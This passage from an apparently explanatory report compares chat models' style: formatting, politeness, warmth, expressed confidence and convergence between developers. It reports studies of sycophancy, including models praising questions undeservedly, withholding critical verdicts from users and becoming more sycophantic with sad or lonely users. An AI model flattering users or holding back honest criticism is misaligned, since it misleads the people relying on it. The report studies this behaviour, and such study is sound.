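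Too much structure is easier to see in specialist work. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), expert reference answers to legal questions averaged 536 words, compared with about 2,320 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 990 for GPT-5.5. Longer answers were generally more accurate, but GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with one of the shortest averages, so length itself probably didn't make answers correct. Much of the extra text was section headings, background law and step-by-step treatment of undisputed points, while the experts just stated the holding and the authorities for it. Headings help readers navigate a 2,320-word answer, but a shorter answer would be more useful to a lawyer who needs only the holding.

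Users can ask for plain prose, though this may not remove the habit behind the formatting. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that heavy markdown and frequent em dashes come from the same tendency to break text into structured pieces, and that the dashes remain when a user forbids markdown. If so, responses to such a request would contain no bold text or lists but would keep some of the same choppy rhythm.

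## Politeness, warmth, praise and expressed confidence by developer

The choice of judge model affects scores for social traits much more than scores for formatting. The scores below come from the same run by Findeis and colleagues as the main formatting table and are again relative to GPT-4o. The Gemini judge's score is listed first and the Claude judge's second.

| Model | Compliments the question | More polite | Friendlier | More enthusiastic | More empathetic |
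|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | -0.07 / -0.08 | -0.22 / -0.24 | -0.17 / -0.13 | -0.08 / -0.15 | -0.09 / -0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | -0.02 / 0.02 | -0.10 / -0.21 | -0.02 / 0.24 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.04 / 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | -0.05 / 0.02 | -0.23 / -0.37 | -0.09 / 0.22 | 0.02 / 0.20 | -0.03 / 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | -0.01 / -0.01 | -0.15 / -0.36 | -0.01 / 0.29 | 0.06 / 0.20 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
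| GPT-5-Chat | 0.20 / 0.26 | 0.18 / -0.15 | 0.26 / 0.43 | 0.11 / 0.38 | 0.15 / 0.20 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | -0.10 / -0.13 | -0.28 / -0.51 | -0.18 / -0.17 | -0.14 / -0.20 | -0.09 / -0.14 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0.00 / -0.02 | -0.23 / -0.57 | 0.14 / 0.44 | -0.05 / 0.17 | 0.09 / 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.47 / -0.22 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.30 / 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | -0.03 / 0.05 | -0.18 / -0.42 | -0.10 / 0.05 | 0.01 / 0.13 | 0.03 / -0.10 |
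| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.03 / 0.14 | -0.07 / -0.34 | 0.04 / 0.24 | 0.12 / 0.27 | 0.14 / 0.08 |

With the Gemini judge, the margin of error is at most about ±0.07. Of these five traits, the human check covered only politeness, so the best available evidence for the other four is whether the two judges agree.

### Compliments

Two models from 2025 stand out, Gemini 2.5 Pro with scores of 0.55 and 0.49 and GPT-5-Chat with 0.20 and 0.26. A model's strength can't exceed the share of pairs it wins, and an answer should win on this trait only if it contains a compliment. Gemini 2.5 Pro must therefore have praised the question in at least about half of its answers, and GPT-5-Chat in at least a fifth. The prompts were ordinary requests from Chatbot Arena users, so much of this praise was probably undeserved.

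Later models score close to zero, although the Claude judge gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.14. A score of zero means that a model compliments the user about as often as GPT-4o does. For GPT-5.1-Chat to get its negative scores, GPT-4o must have won at least 10 pairs in 100 with one judge and 13 with the other, so GPT-4o complimented the question at least that often. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.3-Chat score almost exactly zero, so they probably praise the question in at least one everyday answer in ten.

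The reference model is the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in the spring of 2025. The other models would presumably have scored lower against that update.

The biggest difference in the data is between two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The experimental version of April 2025 scored 0.92 for compliments when compared with the public version. By the same reasoning, it praised the question in at least 92% of its answers.

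All these scores measure praise for the user's question. The low scores of recent models are good evidence that they praise questions less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but weak evidence about how much they flatter users' work.

### Politeness

Both judges rated GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat as clearly less polite than GPT-4o. They also agreed on whether each of the four Claude models and the two newer Gemini models was more or less polite than GPT-4o, though the Claude judge usually found a bigger difference. The judges disagreed on GPT-5-Chat (0.18 and -0.15) and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini judge rated both models as more polite than GPT-4o, and the Claude judge rated both as less polite.

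Those two models also give the most compliments, which suggests an explanation. Across the ten models, the Gemini judge's politeness scores correlate strongly with its friendliness scores (about 0.9). The Claude judge's politeness scores correlate only weakly with its friendliness scores (about 0.2) but strongly with its scores for formal language (0.8). The Gemini judge's politeness scores may partly reflect compliments and friendliness, which linguists would call positive politeness. The Claude judge's scores seem to depend more on formal courtesy, which is closer to negative politeness. Ten models are too few to prove this, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has a large effect on the first correlation, but it would explain how GPT-5-Chat can be rated both more and less polite than GPT-4o, depending on the judge.

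GPT-5.3-Chat shows why politeness and warmth need separate scores. Both judges found it friendlier but less polite than GPT-4o, and much more casual (0.33 and 0.74 for casual language).

#### How models judge a bad performance

Zhao and Hawkins tested politeness more directly, by asking models what a character would say about someone else's performance. In their first experiment, the models chose from eight phrases, which combined "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". The instructions gave the speaker the goal of being informative, being kind, or both. A fourth condition gave no goal, to show what a model does by default. The table shows how closely each model's default choices matched its choices under each goal, where 1 is a perfect match in rank order.

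| Model | Informative | Kind | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

When given no goal, GPT-4o behaved almost exactly as if it had been told to inform, while the Claude and Llama models behaved as if they had also been told to be kind. When the goal was only to inform and the performance was poor, people often chose "was bad", but the models sometimes used softer wording.

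Choosing from a menu of eight phrases may exaggerate some habits. In the second experiment, where the models overused negative politeness, people and the same three models wrote their own feedback. Of the 1,248 replies, 527 evaluated the performance with an adjective, as the menu phrases do, and only 35 of those used a negation such as "wasn't terrible".

In an experiment, 156 people compared human and model replies and preferred the model's reply in 66% of comparisons. The preference was strongest when the goal was to be informative. A habit that differs from human usage can therefore still please readers, at least in single short replies. The experiment couldn't test whether a chatbot that kept adding "perhaps" and "slightly" to its praise would annoy readers after a week.

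Zhao and Hawkins found too much negative politeness in models, and most of the models in the first table are less polite than GPT-4o. These findings are compatible because Zhao and Hawkins compared models, including GPT-4o, with people. A newer model can be less polite than GPT-4o and still hedge its praise more than a person would.

### Friendliness, enthusiasm and empathy

Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the warmest of the ten models by every measure in the table. Gemini 3 Pro was much cooler, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell between the two. OpenAI's models also became cooler from GPT-5-Chat to GPT-5.1-Chat, then warmer with GPT-5.3-Chat. The Claude judge rated GPT-5.3-Chat about as friendly as GPT-5-Chat, but the Gemini judge rated it less friendly.

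The friendliness scores of Claude's recent models depend on the judge. With the Gemini judge, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7 are about as friendly as GPT-4o or slightly less so. With the Claude judge, they are friendlier, at 0.22 to 0.29. The Claude judge apparently picks an answer on less evidence of friendliness, rather than favouring its own family. It also rated GPT-5.3-Chat 0.30 higher than the Gemini judge did. After allowing for such differences, Findeis and colleagues found that the choice of judge moved the Claude models' friendliness scores by only 0.07 relative to the GPT models' scores.

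The same pattern is stronger for humour. The Gemini judge scored every model at 0.06 or below, while the Claude judge gave GPT-5.3-Chat 0.46, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.34 and Opus 4.7 0.32. The Gemini judge may count only outright jokes, and the Claude judge may also count playful phrasing.

Another sign of engagement is ending an answer with a follow-up question. A program could check most of these signs, and the two judges agree on them to within 0.1.

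| Model | Ends with a follow-up question |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.46 / 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.23 / 0.25 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0.16 / 0.21 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | 0.07 / -0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | -0.10 / -0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | -0.14 / -0.10 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro often praised the user's question, but it asked fewer follow-up questions than GPT-4o. GPT-5-Chat did more of both. Users who find chatbots pushy might object more to follow-up questions than to praise, so the two are worth scoring separately.

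The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick differ more in warmth than the other models in these tables do. Compared with the public version, the experimental one scored 0.95 for enthusiasm, 0.92 for friendliness, 0.87 for expressing emotion and 0.84 for empathy.

#### The limits of everyday prompts

A request for a regular expression or a recipe rarely calls for empathy. In the wider Arena data, the Gemini judge found a difference in empathy in only 26% of pairs. The scores in the first table are therefore weak evidence of how a model responds to a grieving user.

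*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, used simulated multi-turn conversations on more personal subjects. A judge model scored 48,540 conversations with ten models for behaviour that experts consider good or bad for users. Emotional support was a common strength. Across all subjects, the best and worst models differed by 15.9 percentage points in how often they showed desirable behaviour, but by 38.6 points in how often they avoided undesirable behaviour. A test that measures only supportive wording could therefore miss the larger differences between models.

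The rankings in ImpactBench also changed with the benchmark, the age of the simulated user and the weight given to each result. Two careful studies can therefore rank the same developer differently without either being wrong. For example, a model might respond well to a lonely teenager but be too familiar with a retired engineer.

The main comparison of the newest models is AA-PersonalityBench, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis published in October 2026. Meta's Muse Wonder scored high on warmth, while xAI's Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored low.

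### Agreement and withheld criticism

Sycophancy can be praise, silence about a fault, or giving in on a fact. A model may do one of these and not the others, so a single sycophancy score may not show which ones it does.

Few of the everyday prompts contain a factual error, so they barely test factual sycophancy. All ten models scored between -0.02 and 0.02 with both judges for "agrees with user even if factually incorrect", but this doesn't show that they resist equally well. The usual test is to ask a question with a known answer, have the user object to the correct reply, and record whether the model abandons it. On general agreement with the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.08 with one judge and 0.09 with the other.

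#### What models tell the person concerned

Li and colleagues instead studied whether models withhold criticism from users. They asked models to comment on the narrator of a Reddit post, then sent the same post as if the user had written it. They used 200 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. To get a stable first opinion, they asked each model five times with different wording and took the majority verdict.

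The percentages they report for three of the seven models translate into these numbers of posts:

| Model | Judged the narrator to be in the wrong | Withheld that verdict from the user | Told the user they were in the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 188 | 52 | 136 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 175 | 81 | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 143 | 58 | 87 |

The last column includes one post for Llama and two for GPT-5 where the model criticised the user but not the narrator.

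GPT-5 and Claude withheld a critical verdict on similar shares of the 200 posts (29% and 26%). GPT-5 looks much more sycophantic when the rate is calculated only from the critical verdicts each model reached. By that measure, Claude withheld 27.7%, the lowest rate of the seven models, and GPT-5 withheld 40.6%, the second highest after Llama. Claude's users heard more criticism than GPT-5's mainly because Claude reached critical verdicts more often.

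Whether that is a good thing depends on how many of the narrators really were in the wrong. Claude blamed 94% of them, while Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Alibaba model, blamed 58%. Li and colleagues chose not to use human verdicts as the standard because a model may have different moral views from people without being sycophantic. Their method shows whether a model changes its verdict in the user's favor, but not whether the original verdict was fair.

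However, the first prompt asked for a comment on the narrator's actions, while the second contained only the post, so some models may have left out a verdict because nobody explicitly asked for one. Sending the post as a third person's story, again without instructions, would show how much of the change is due to the missing request. The missing request can't easily explain why the models differ, since they all got the same prompts, but some may be more inclined than others to volunteer an opinion.

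A second set of 400 posts contained unpopular opinions. Even when the opinions were not attributed to anyone, GPT-4o fully agreed with 16% of the posts and took no position on another 19%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fully agreed with 0.3% and took no position on 3.6%, and GPT-5 was in between on both. GPT-4o would rank as the most sycophantic of the three if only agreement were counted, although its agreement here could not have been an attempt to please an opinion's author.

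#### When the user is sad or lonely

Li and colleagues then told the models that the user had been feeling sad, angry, lonely, distressed, happy, optimistic or content. In some runs this information was in the system prompt, as an app might store it in memory, and in others the user mentioned it in an earlier message.

Most models became more sycophantic when they had information about the user's mood. Negative states had the largest effect, especially loneliness and distress. Gemini 2.5 Flash's sycophancy on the conflict posts rose by 17 to 25 percentage points. Without mood information, it had ranked in the middle, below GPT-5 and above Claude, so its rank depends on whether the test includes upset users.

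The models often evaded the question rather than siding with the user. In the earlier juror example, the model left out its mild suggestion about disclosing the connection once it was told that the user had been feeling sad lately, and instead said it was understandable to feel some satisfaction at the outcome.

Li and colleagues recognise that models often adjust their tone, politeness and empathy to the user, and they scored the verdict separately from these features. A reply with three sentences of sympathy about the user's bad week still counts as critical if it then says "but you should have told the judge".

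#### Other tests of sycophancy

Anthropic reported that Claude showed sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The share was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

The 25% is close to the 27.7% that Li and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the two figures are shares of different things. Anthropic counted all its relationship conversations, many of which may have given Claude no reason to criticise anyone, while Li and colleagues counted only cases in which Claude had already found fault. Anthropic's figure could have been higher if it had included only conversations where criticism was due.

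On AA-PersonalityBench, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most sycophantic model, while Grok 4.7 scored very low on sycophancy and low on warmth. The two traits don't have to go together, since a warm model can still point out a mistake.

Gemini 4 Argon's result seems to conflict with the modest scores of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro for compliments and agreement. The simplest explanation is that Gemini 4 Argon is a newer model. The tests also differ, because everyday prompts seldom contain a false belief or a bad plan and so give models fewer chances to be sycophantic. Running the older Gemini models on AA-PersonalityBench, or Gemini 4 Argon on the everyday prompts, would help distinguish between these explanations.

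The results also depend on the standard of comparison. Findeis and colleagues compare every model with GPT-4o, while Li and colleagues compare each model with its own opinion. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 18 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, uses a judge model to score answers against detailed written criteria. A model that agrees with everyone about everything would score badly on such criteria but do well in Li and colleagues' test, because its opinion never changes.

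### Confidence, caveats and admitted uncertainty

"Cautious" can describe several different ways of answering. Suppose a user asks whether the 8:15 train to Leeds will run tomorrow.

- A firm answer is "Yes."
- A hedge weakens the claim: "It should do."
- A caveat adds a condition: "Yes, unless tomorrow is a bank holiday."
- Admitted uncertainty tells the user what the model doesn't know: "I can't see live timetables, so I'm not sure."
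- An evasive answer avoids the question: "Train travel depends on many factors."

Caveats and admissions may be the most useful of the five, while evasive answers are useless. Findeis and colleagues score confident statements, acknowledgement of limitations or uncertainty, and an avoidant tone as traits, but they don't score hedges or caveats as such.

| Model | More confident statements | Acknowledges limits or uncertainty | More avoidant tone |
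|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.00 / 0.13 | -0.02 / -0.02 | -0.01 / 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.00 / -0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.14 / 0.30 | 0.01 / -0.04 | -0.01 / -0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.02 / 0.07 | -0.01 / -0.14 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.13 / -0.18 | -0.01 / 0.10 | -0.01 / -0.15 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | -0.12 / 0.44 | -0.02 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.32 |
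| GPT-5.3-Chat | 0.01 / 0.22 | 0.02 / 0.20 | -0.02 / 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 / 0.07 | -0.06 / -0.18 | -0.03 / -0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.41 / 0.39 | -0.05 / -0.15 | -0.03 / -0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.48 / 0.27 | -0.04 / -0.17 | -0.03 / -0.25 |

The most reliable result is that Gemini models express uncertainty less than the others. All three score below GPT-4o, and both judges rank them in the bottom three. The Gemini judge's scores are only -0.04 to -0.06, but their confidence intervals exclude zero.

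The evidence that the Gemini models are also the most confident is weaker. They rank in the top three places with the Gemini judge, but with the Claude judge GPT-5.1-Chat ranks first and Gemini 2.5 Pro is barely above GPT-4o. Relative to the GPT models, the Gemini models scored 0.39 higher on confidence with the Gemini judge than with the Claude judge, one of the largest such gaps for any trait. The Gemini judge may give higher scores to its own family's way of sounding sure, or the two judges may use different criteria for "confident".

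The ratings of GPT-5.1-Chat suggest the second explanation is at least part of it, since neither judge belongs to its family. The Gemini judge rated it less confident than GPT-4o (-0.12), while the Claude judge rated it much more confident (0.44). The model's answers are very short, and the Claude judge also rated it much higher than the Gemini judge did for giving conclusions without full reasoning (0.58 compared with 0.05). A bare "Yes" sounds confident, but a judge that expects confidence to come with reasons may rate it lower. The human labellers often disagreed about confidence too.

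The Claude judge also scored GPT-5.1-Chat as more avoidant than GPT-4o, which is surprising given GPT-5.1-Chat's high score for confidence. Perhaps some of its short answers were blunt and others left out what the user wanted, but checking this would require reading the answers.

A model can be both confident and candid about its limits by stating plainly what it knows and what it doesn't. Claude Opus 4.7 makes firmer statements than GPT-4o according to both judges, yet it admits limits about as often. With the Claude judge, GPT-5.3-Chat scores higher than GPT-4o on both traits (0.22 and 0.20).

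The Gemini models were also the most confident and the least likely to admit uncertainty on AA-PersonalityBench, where Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 100 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97. This suggests that later Gemini models are still reluctant to admit doubt. The agreement between the two benchmarks also makes it less likely that the older result was only a quirk of the two judges.

Ranking models by how many caveats they add could produce a different order. The unsupported qualifications that Liao and colleagues found in GPT-6-astra's revisions are mostly caveats, and they appeared when users wanted a text that would survive peer review. Everyday questions might produce far fewer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models lack confidence in general, nor do the Gemini scores show that Gemini would add fewer caveats to a research paper.

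#### Whether confidence matches accuracy

The confidence scores from Findeis and colleagues measure how firmly a model words its answers. They don't show whether that confidence is justified, and the judge's scores for factual correctness are too unreliable to show it either. Testing this properly requires questions with known answers.

Suppose two models each answer 100 such questions and both get 80 right. A researcher then sorts the answers by whether the wording is firm or hedged.

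| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Firm answers | 90, of which 72 are right (80%) | 70, of which 66 are right (94%) |
| Hedged answers | 10, of which 8 are right (80%) | 30, of which 14 are right (47%) |

Model X would score higher for confidence than Model Y, but its firm answers are wrong as often as its hedged ones, so its wording doesn't help the user spot mistakes. Model Y sounds less sure, but a user who double-checks only its hedged answers will catch 16 of its 20 mistakes, compared with two of Model X's.

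The same table for the leading models would show whether it is a problem that Gemini rarely expresses uncertainty. It matters little if Gemini is nearly always right when it sounds sure, but if it sounds just as sure when it is wrong, users can't tell which answers to doubt. The questions would need to be hard enough for every model to get a fair number wrong, since the comparison requires wrong answers as well as right ones.

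## Whether the developers' styles are converging

The profiles in the last two sections differ, sometimes sharply, but several studies argue that chat models are very similar. "Converging" can mean that the models are already similar or that they are becoming more so. A study that tests models from a single period can support only the first claim.

### A shared order of traits

*Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast. In each trial, the system prompt gave the model two traits, such as "structured" and "playful", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. A judge model, GLM-4.5 Air, then read the answer and guessed the choice. Each model completed 10,256 trials with pairs drawn from 144 traits, so each trait came up about 140 times per model. The researchers converted the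 results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a win raises a trait's rating and a loss lowers it.

The ratings ranked the 144 traits for each model. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.763 across all 36 pairs. It was lowest for Alibaba's Qwen3 and a small model called Trinity-Mini (0.636) and highest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 (0.906). Traits such as "structured", "systematic" and "precise" ranked near the top, and "sycophantic" ranked in the bottom 15 for all nine models.

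The models differed most on traits in the middle of the list. The standard deviation of a trait's rank across models averaged 9 places for the top 20 traits and 22.5 for those ranked 51 to 100. The standard deviation was 37 for "poetic" and 31 for "playful". The Qwen, Grok and Mistral models chose creative traits more readily than the others, and GPT-5.1 chose them least.

Part of this pattern results from averaging. A trait can average near the top only if nearly every model ranks it highly, but it can average in the middle even if half the models rank it first and half rank it last. Even on the middle traits, though, the models agree far more than they would by chance, since random rankings would give a standard deviation of about 40 places.

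### Weak points of the trait test

Choosing a word for a trait is different from showing that trait by default. "Sycophantic" is a criticism, so a model choosing between "sycophantic" and "precise" has a reason to avoid it. When a user shares a bad poem, the model doesn't face that choice and may still flatter them. "Sycophantic" was among GPT-5.1's bottom 15 trait words, but in tests by Li and colleagues, its close relative GPT-5 withheld 40.6% of its critical verdicts from the users concerned.

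The results also depend on a single judge. Krishna and colleagues used a version of GLM-4.5 Air without post-training, hoping that it would have fewer preferences of its own, but they accept that it may still be biased. If it tended to pick "structured" whenever it was unsure, that trait would rise in all nine rankings and the models would look more alike than they are. Random mistakes would make them look less alike.

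To save money, the researchers mostly tested smaller or cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5. They argue that models in one family have similar capabilities and make similar errors, but that is weak evidence about style. Modarres and colleagues provide better evidence. Their classifier could tell Llama 3.1 8B from the much larger Llama 3.1 70B only 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Size may therefore matter little to style within one generation, at least for Llama. The classifier did better across generations, telling Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 4 Maverick 72% of the time.

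The study also has no human comparison. Nine customer service workers would probably prefer "precise" to "foolish" too, so some of the agreement between the models may come from the task of answering questions.

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had 16 models continue human-written texts from the first 500 words, then compared the results with the real continuations. Most of the models drifted in the same directions, for example from a personal, involved style towards a more informational one, even though the chat models were told to keep the style of the text. Some models stayed very close to the original style. The models are old, but this is better evidence of a shared tendency than the trait test because it measures ordinary writing.

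### Similar ideas in different words

The best-known case that models are alike concerns what they write about. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 70 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts using embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when two texts have similar content. For the 25 models it covers in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, most models compared it to a river. Some answers also shared wording, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a line of iPhone cases with the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

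Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarities need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated prompts, which have a similarity of only about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. If one answer calls time a river and another calls it a thief, for example, their similarity is typically about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in one of the original tests. A real effect remains, but it is smaller than the first baseline suggested. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, but nobody has yet measured how often people would give the same answers to these prompts.

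The bigger problem for studying style is that embeddings barely capture it. Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity correlated moderately with the ratings for meaning (0.42) but not significantly with those for form (0.14).

Qiu and colleagues therefore measured 25 features separately in 18 models. For each feature, they calculated the average difference between two answers from the same model, between two models' answers to the same prompt, and between random answers to any prompts:

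Similarity = (random − between models) ÷ (random − same model)

A score of 1 means two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and a score of 0 means they differ as much as random answers do. For stock closings, the average difference was 0.100 within a model, 0.304 between models and 0.327 for random answers, which gives a score of (0.327 − 0.304) ÷ (0.327 − 0.100) = 0.10.

| Feature | Similarity between models |
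|---|---|
| Overall content, measured with embeddings | 0.91 |
| Mix of emotions expressed | 0.80 |
| Use of lists | 0.70 |
| Length | 0.43 |
| Use of bold or italics | 0.36 |
| Use of headings | 0.24 |
| Stock openings | 0.12 |
| Stock closings | 0.10 |

The models were very similar in content and fairly similar in emotional tone, but each began and ended its answers in its own way.

### Why similar models are still easy to identify

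Two models can show the same traits in the same order of frequency and still differ in how often they show each one. For example, two models might both be structured more often than playful, and playful more often than poetic, while one uses headings in 90% of its answers and the other in 50%. Anyone who reads ten answers from each will probably notice the difference. Formatting gaps between real models can be large. Gemini 3.1 Pro uses far more bold text than GPT-4o, and GPT-5.3-Chat uses less than GPT-4o.

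How easily a classifier can tell models apart also depends on how consistent each model is. If one model's answers average 300 words and another's average 350, length is a poor clue when both often vary by 100 words, but an excellent one when they vary by only ten. Two models could therefore become more similar on average yet easier to tell apart. This helps to explain how a classifier could identify the source of 97.1% of answers in the test by Sun and colleagues even if the models had much in common.

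Some habits persist when a model tries to write like someone else. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated reviews written by particular people, but a map of the results still showed a separate cluster for each model.

However, models from different developers are sometimes as similar to each other as models from the same developer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares the vocabulary that models used to explain their answers to statistics exam questions. The average similarity between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models was 0.511, the same as among OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models were more similar to one another (0.614). Exam answers require many of the same technical terms, so everyday answers might differ more between developers.

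### Changes over time

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used embeddings to measure how much the content of responses differed between models that different developers released at around the same time. On a task that asked for unusual uses for everyday objects, the average difference fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Because these scores measure content, they are evidence of convergence in ideas rather than in style.

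Qiu and colleagues tracked both in 15 open models, one from each of five families in each year from 2024 to 2026. The average difference between models changed as follows:

| Feature | Change in difference, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use of lists | -40% |
| Overall content | -10% |
| Length | +32% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78% |
| Stock openings | +85% |
| Stock closings | +169% |

These models became more alike in content and in whether they used lists, but less alike in length, vocabulary, openings and closings. Each model's own answers also became more uniform on most measures. The models' sizes changed from year to year, which may explain some of the trends.

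The scores from Findeis and colleagues are also mixed, with the leading developers converging on compliments but not on bold text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's frequent compliments set it apart in 2025, but the latest Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the study score close together. The gap in bold text between the highest and lowest families is about as wide as it was between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though GPT has replaced Claude as the lowest.

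Krishna and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, which allows another comparison over time. "Structured" rose from ninth place in GPT-4o's order to first in GPT-5.1's, while "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th. The correlation between the two OpenAI models was 0.831, so GPT-5.1's order was closer to Claude Haiku 4.5's than to GPT-4o's. This is consistent with convergence, but confirming it would require showing that an older Claude model was further from GPT-4o.

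### Possible causes

Krishna and colleagues attribute the similarity they found to causes such as shared training text, overlapping groups of annotators and similar safety constraints, but they didn't test any of them. Copying from other models' outputs is another possible cause.

#### Shared text

Shared training text is the explanation with the best experimental evidence, though that evidence concerns ideas rather than manner. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) took a version of Llama 3.1 8B with no post-training and trained it on about 1,000 example answers. Thirty of these were metaphors, none about the five topics in the test. The model still had favourite comparisons for most of the topics. The researchers then added an example that compared time to a sandwich. Given the same request, the model compared time to a river instead in 48% of its answers. An implausible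 metaphor took hold only after five to seven repetitions in the training data.

They also tested three models without any post-training, using a prompt that began "Sure! Happy to help." Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. These preferences must have come from the earlier training on text. But Milička and colleagues point out that this text may include chatbot answers, so the effects of shared text and copying can't be fully separated.

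#### Annotators and constraints

The evidence for overlapping annotators is much weaker. Fortier and colleagues found that a model's answers to the same prompt were already very similar before any training on preference data. Later training can still make different models more similar. Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 at each stage and found that the difference in content fell from 0.252 to 0.172 during preference training, but the models' headings, openings and closings had become less alike by the end of post-training. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so these results may not apply to models from rival companies. A proper test would compare copies of one model trained on preferences from the same annotators with copies trained on preferences from different annotators.

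Similar constraints are also a plausible explanation, but equally untested. Every developer wants an assistant that answers questions reliably, which would favour "structured" and "precise" over "poetic". Krishna and colleagues think GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 probably began as the same base model. If so, later training moved "poetic" down 95 places, and some of the similarity between companies may come from similar choices about what an assistant should be like.

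#### Copying

There is good evidence of copying by some models. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, the detectors that mistook Kimi K3 for Claude also mistook Zhipu's GLM-5.3 for Claude. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of the texts by K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the previous Kimi releases, to Moonshot, so Claude doesn't seem to be just a default guess. The detectors also noted Claude's dry wit far more often in the K3 and GLM-5.3 texts than in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models. Anthropic has accused both Moonshot and Zhipu of training on Claude's outputs.

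The detectors attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT. Elon Musk has testified that xAI partly trained on outputs of OpenAI's models, and a US government advisory accuses Alibaba and MiniMax of training on GPT-5's outputs.

Models trained this way can still be distinguishable from their teachers. Modarres and colleagues tested three small models that had learned from larger ones, and could tell each from its teacher between 75% and 99.6% of the time. Copying also doesn't readily explain why GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the closest match in the trait test, since none of these reports involves OpenAI or Anthropic copying the other.

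## Tracing style to what raters reward

Public preference data record which answers raters chose, so they can help test whether a model's style comes from training on such choices. If raters usually pick the longer answer, training on their votes could make a model wordy. If compliments barely affect their choices, a model's flattery probably has another source.

### What Chatbot Arena voters chose

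Findeis and colleagues compared their judge model's choices with Chatbot Arena votes from 10,000 English conversations held between June and August 2024. For these votes, strength shows how far voters favoured the answer with more of a trait. Dividing strength by relevance gives kappa, which is used to calculate the last column.

| Trait | Strength | Pairs in which the answers differ | Voters pick the answer with more of it |
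|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 71% | 62% |
| More verbose | 0.16 | 96% | 58% |
| Compliments the question | 0.02 | 17% | about 56% |
| More polite | 0.01 | 42% | 51% |
| Refuses to answer | -0.05 | 7% | about 14% |

Voters also favoured answers that the judge rated as more factually correct (0.11), more confident (0.10) and richer in examples (0.10). They tended to vote against answers that were more concise (-0.09), had a more avoidant tone (-0.07), admitted more uncertainty (-0.05) or ended with a follow-up question (-0.03). Emoji made no measurable difference (0.00).

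When two answers differed in compliments, voters picked the more complimentary one almost as often as they picked the longer of two answers. But few pairs differed in compliments, so these votes would give a reward model much weaker evidence for praise than for length. The data therefore explain long, formatted, confident answers better than they explain flattery. Training can amplify a slight preference, though, so a strength of 0.02 still doesn't rule out votes as a source of compliments.

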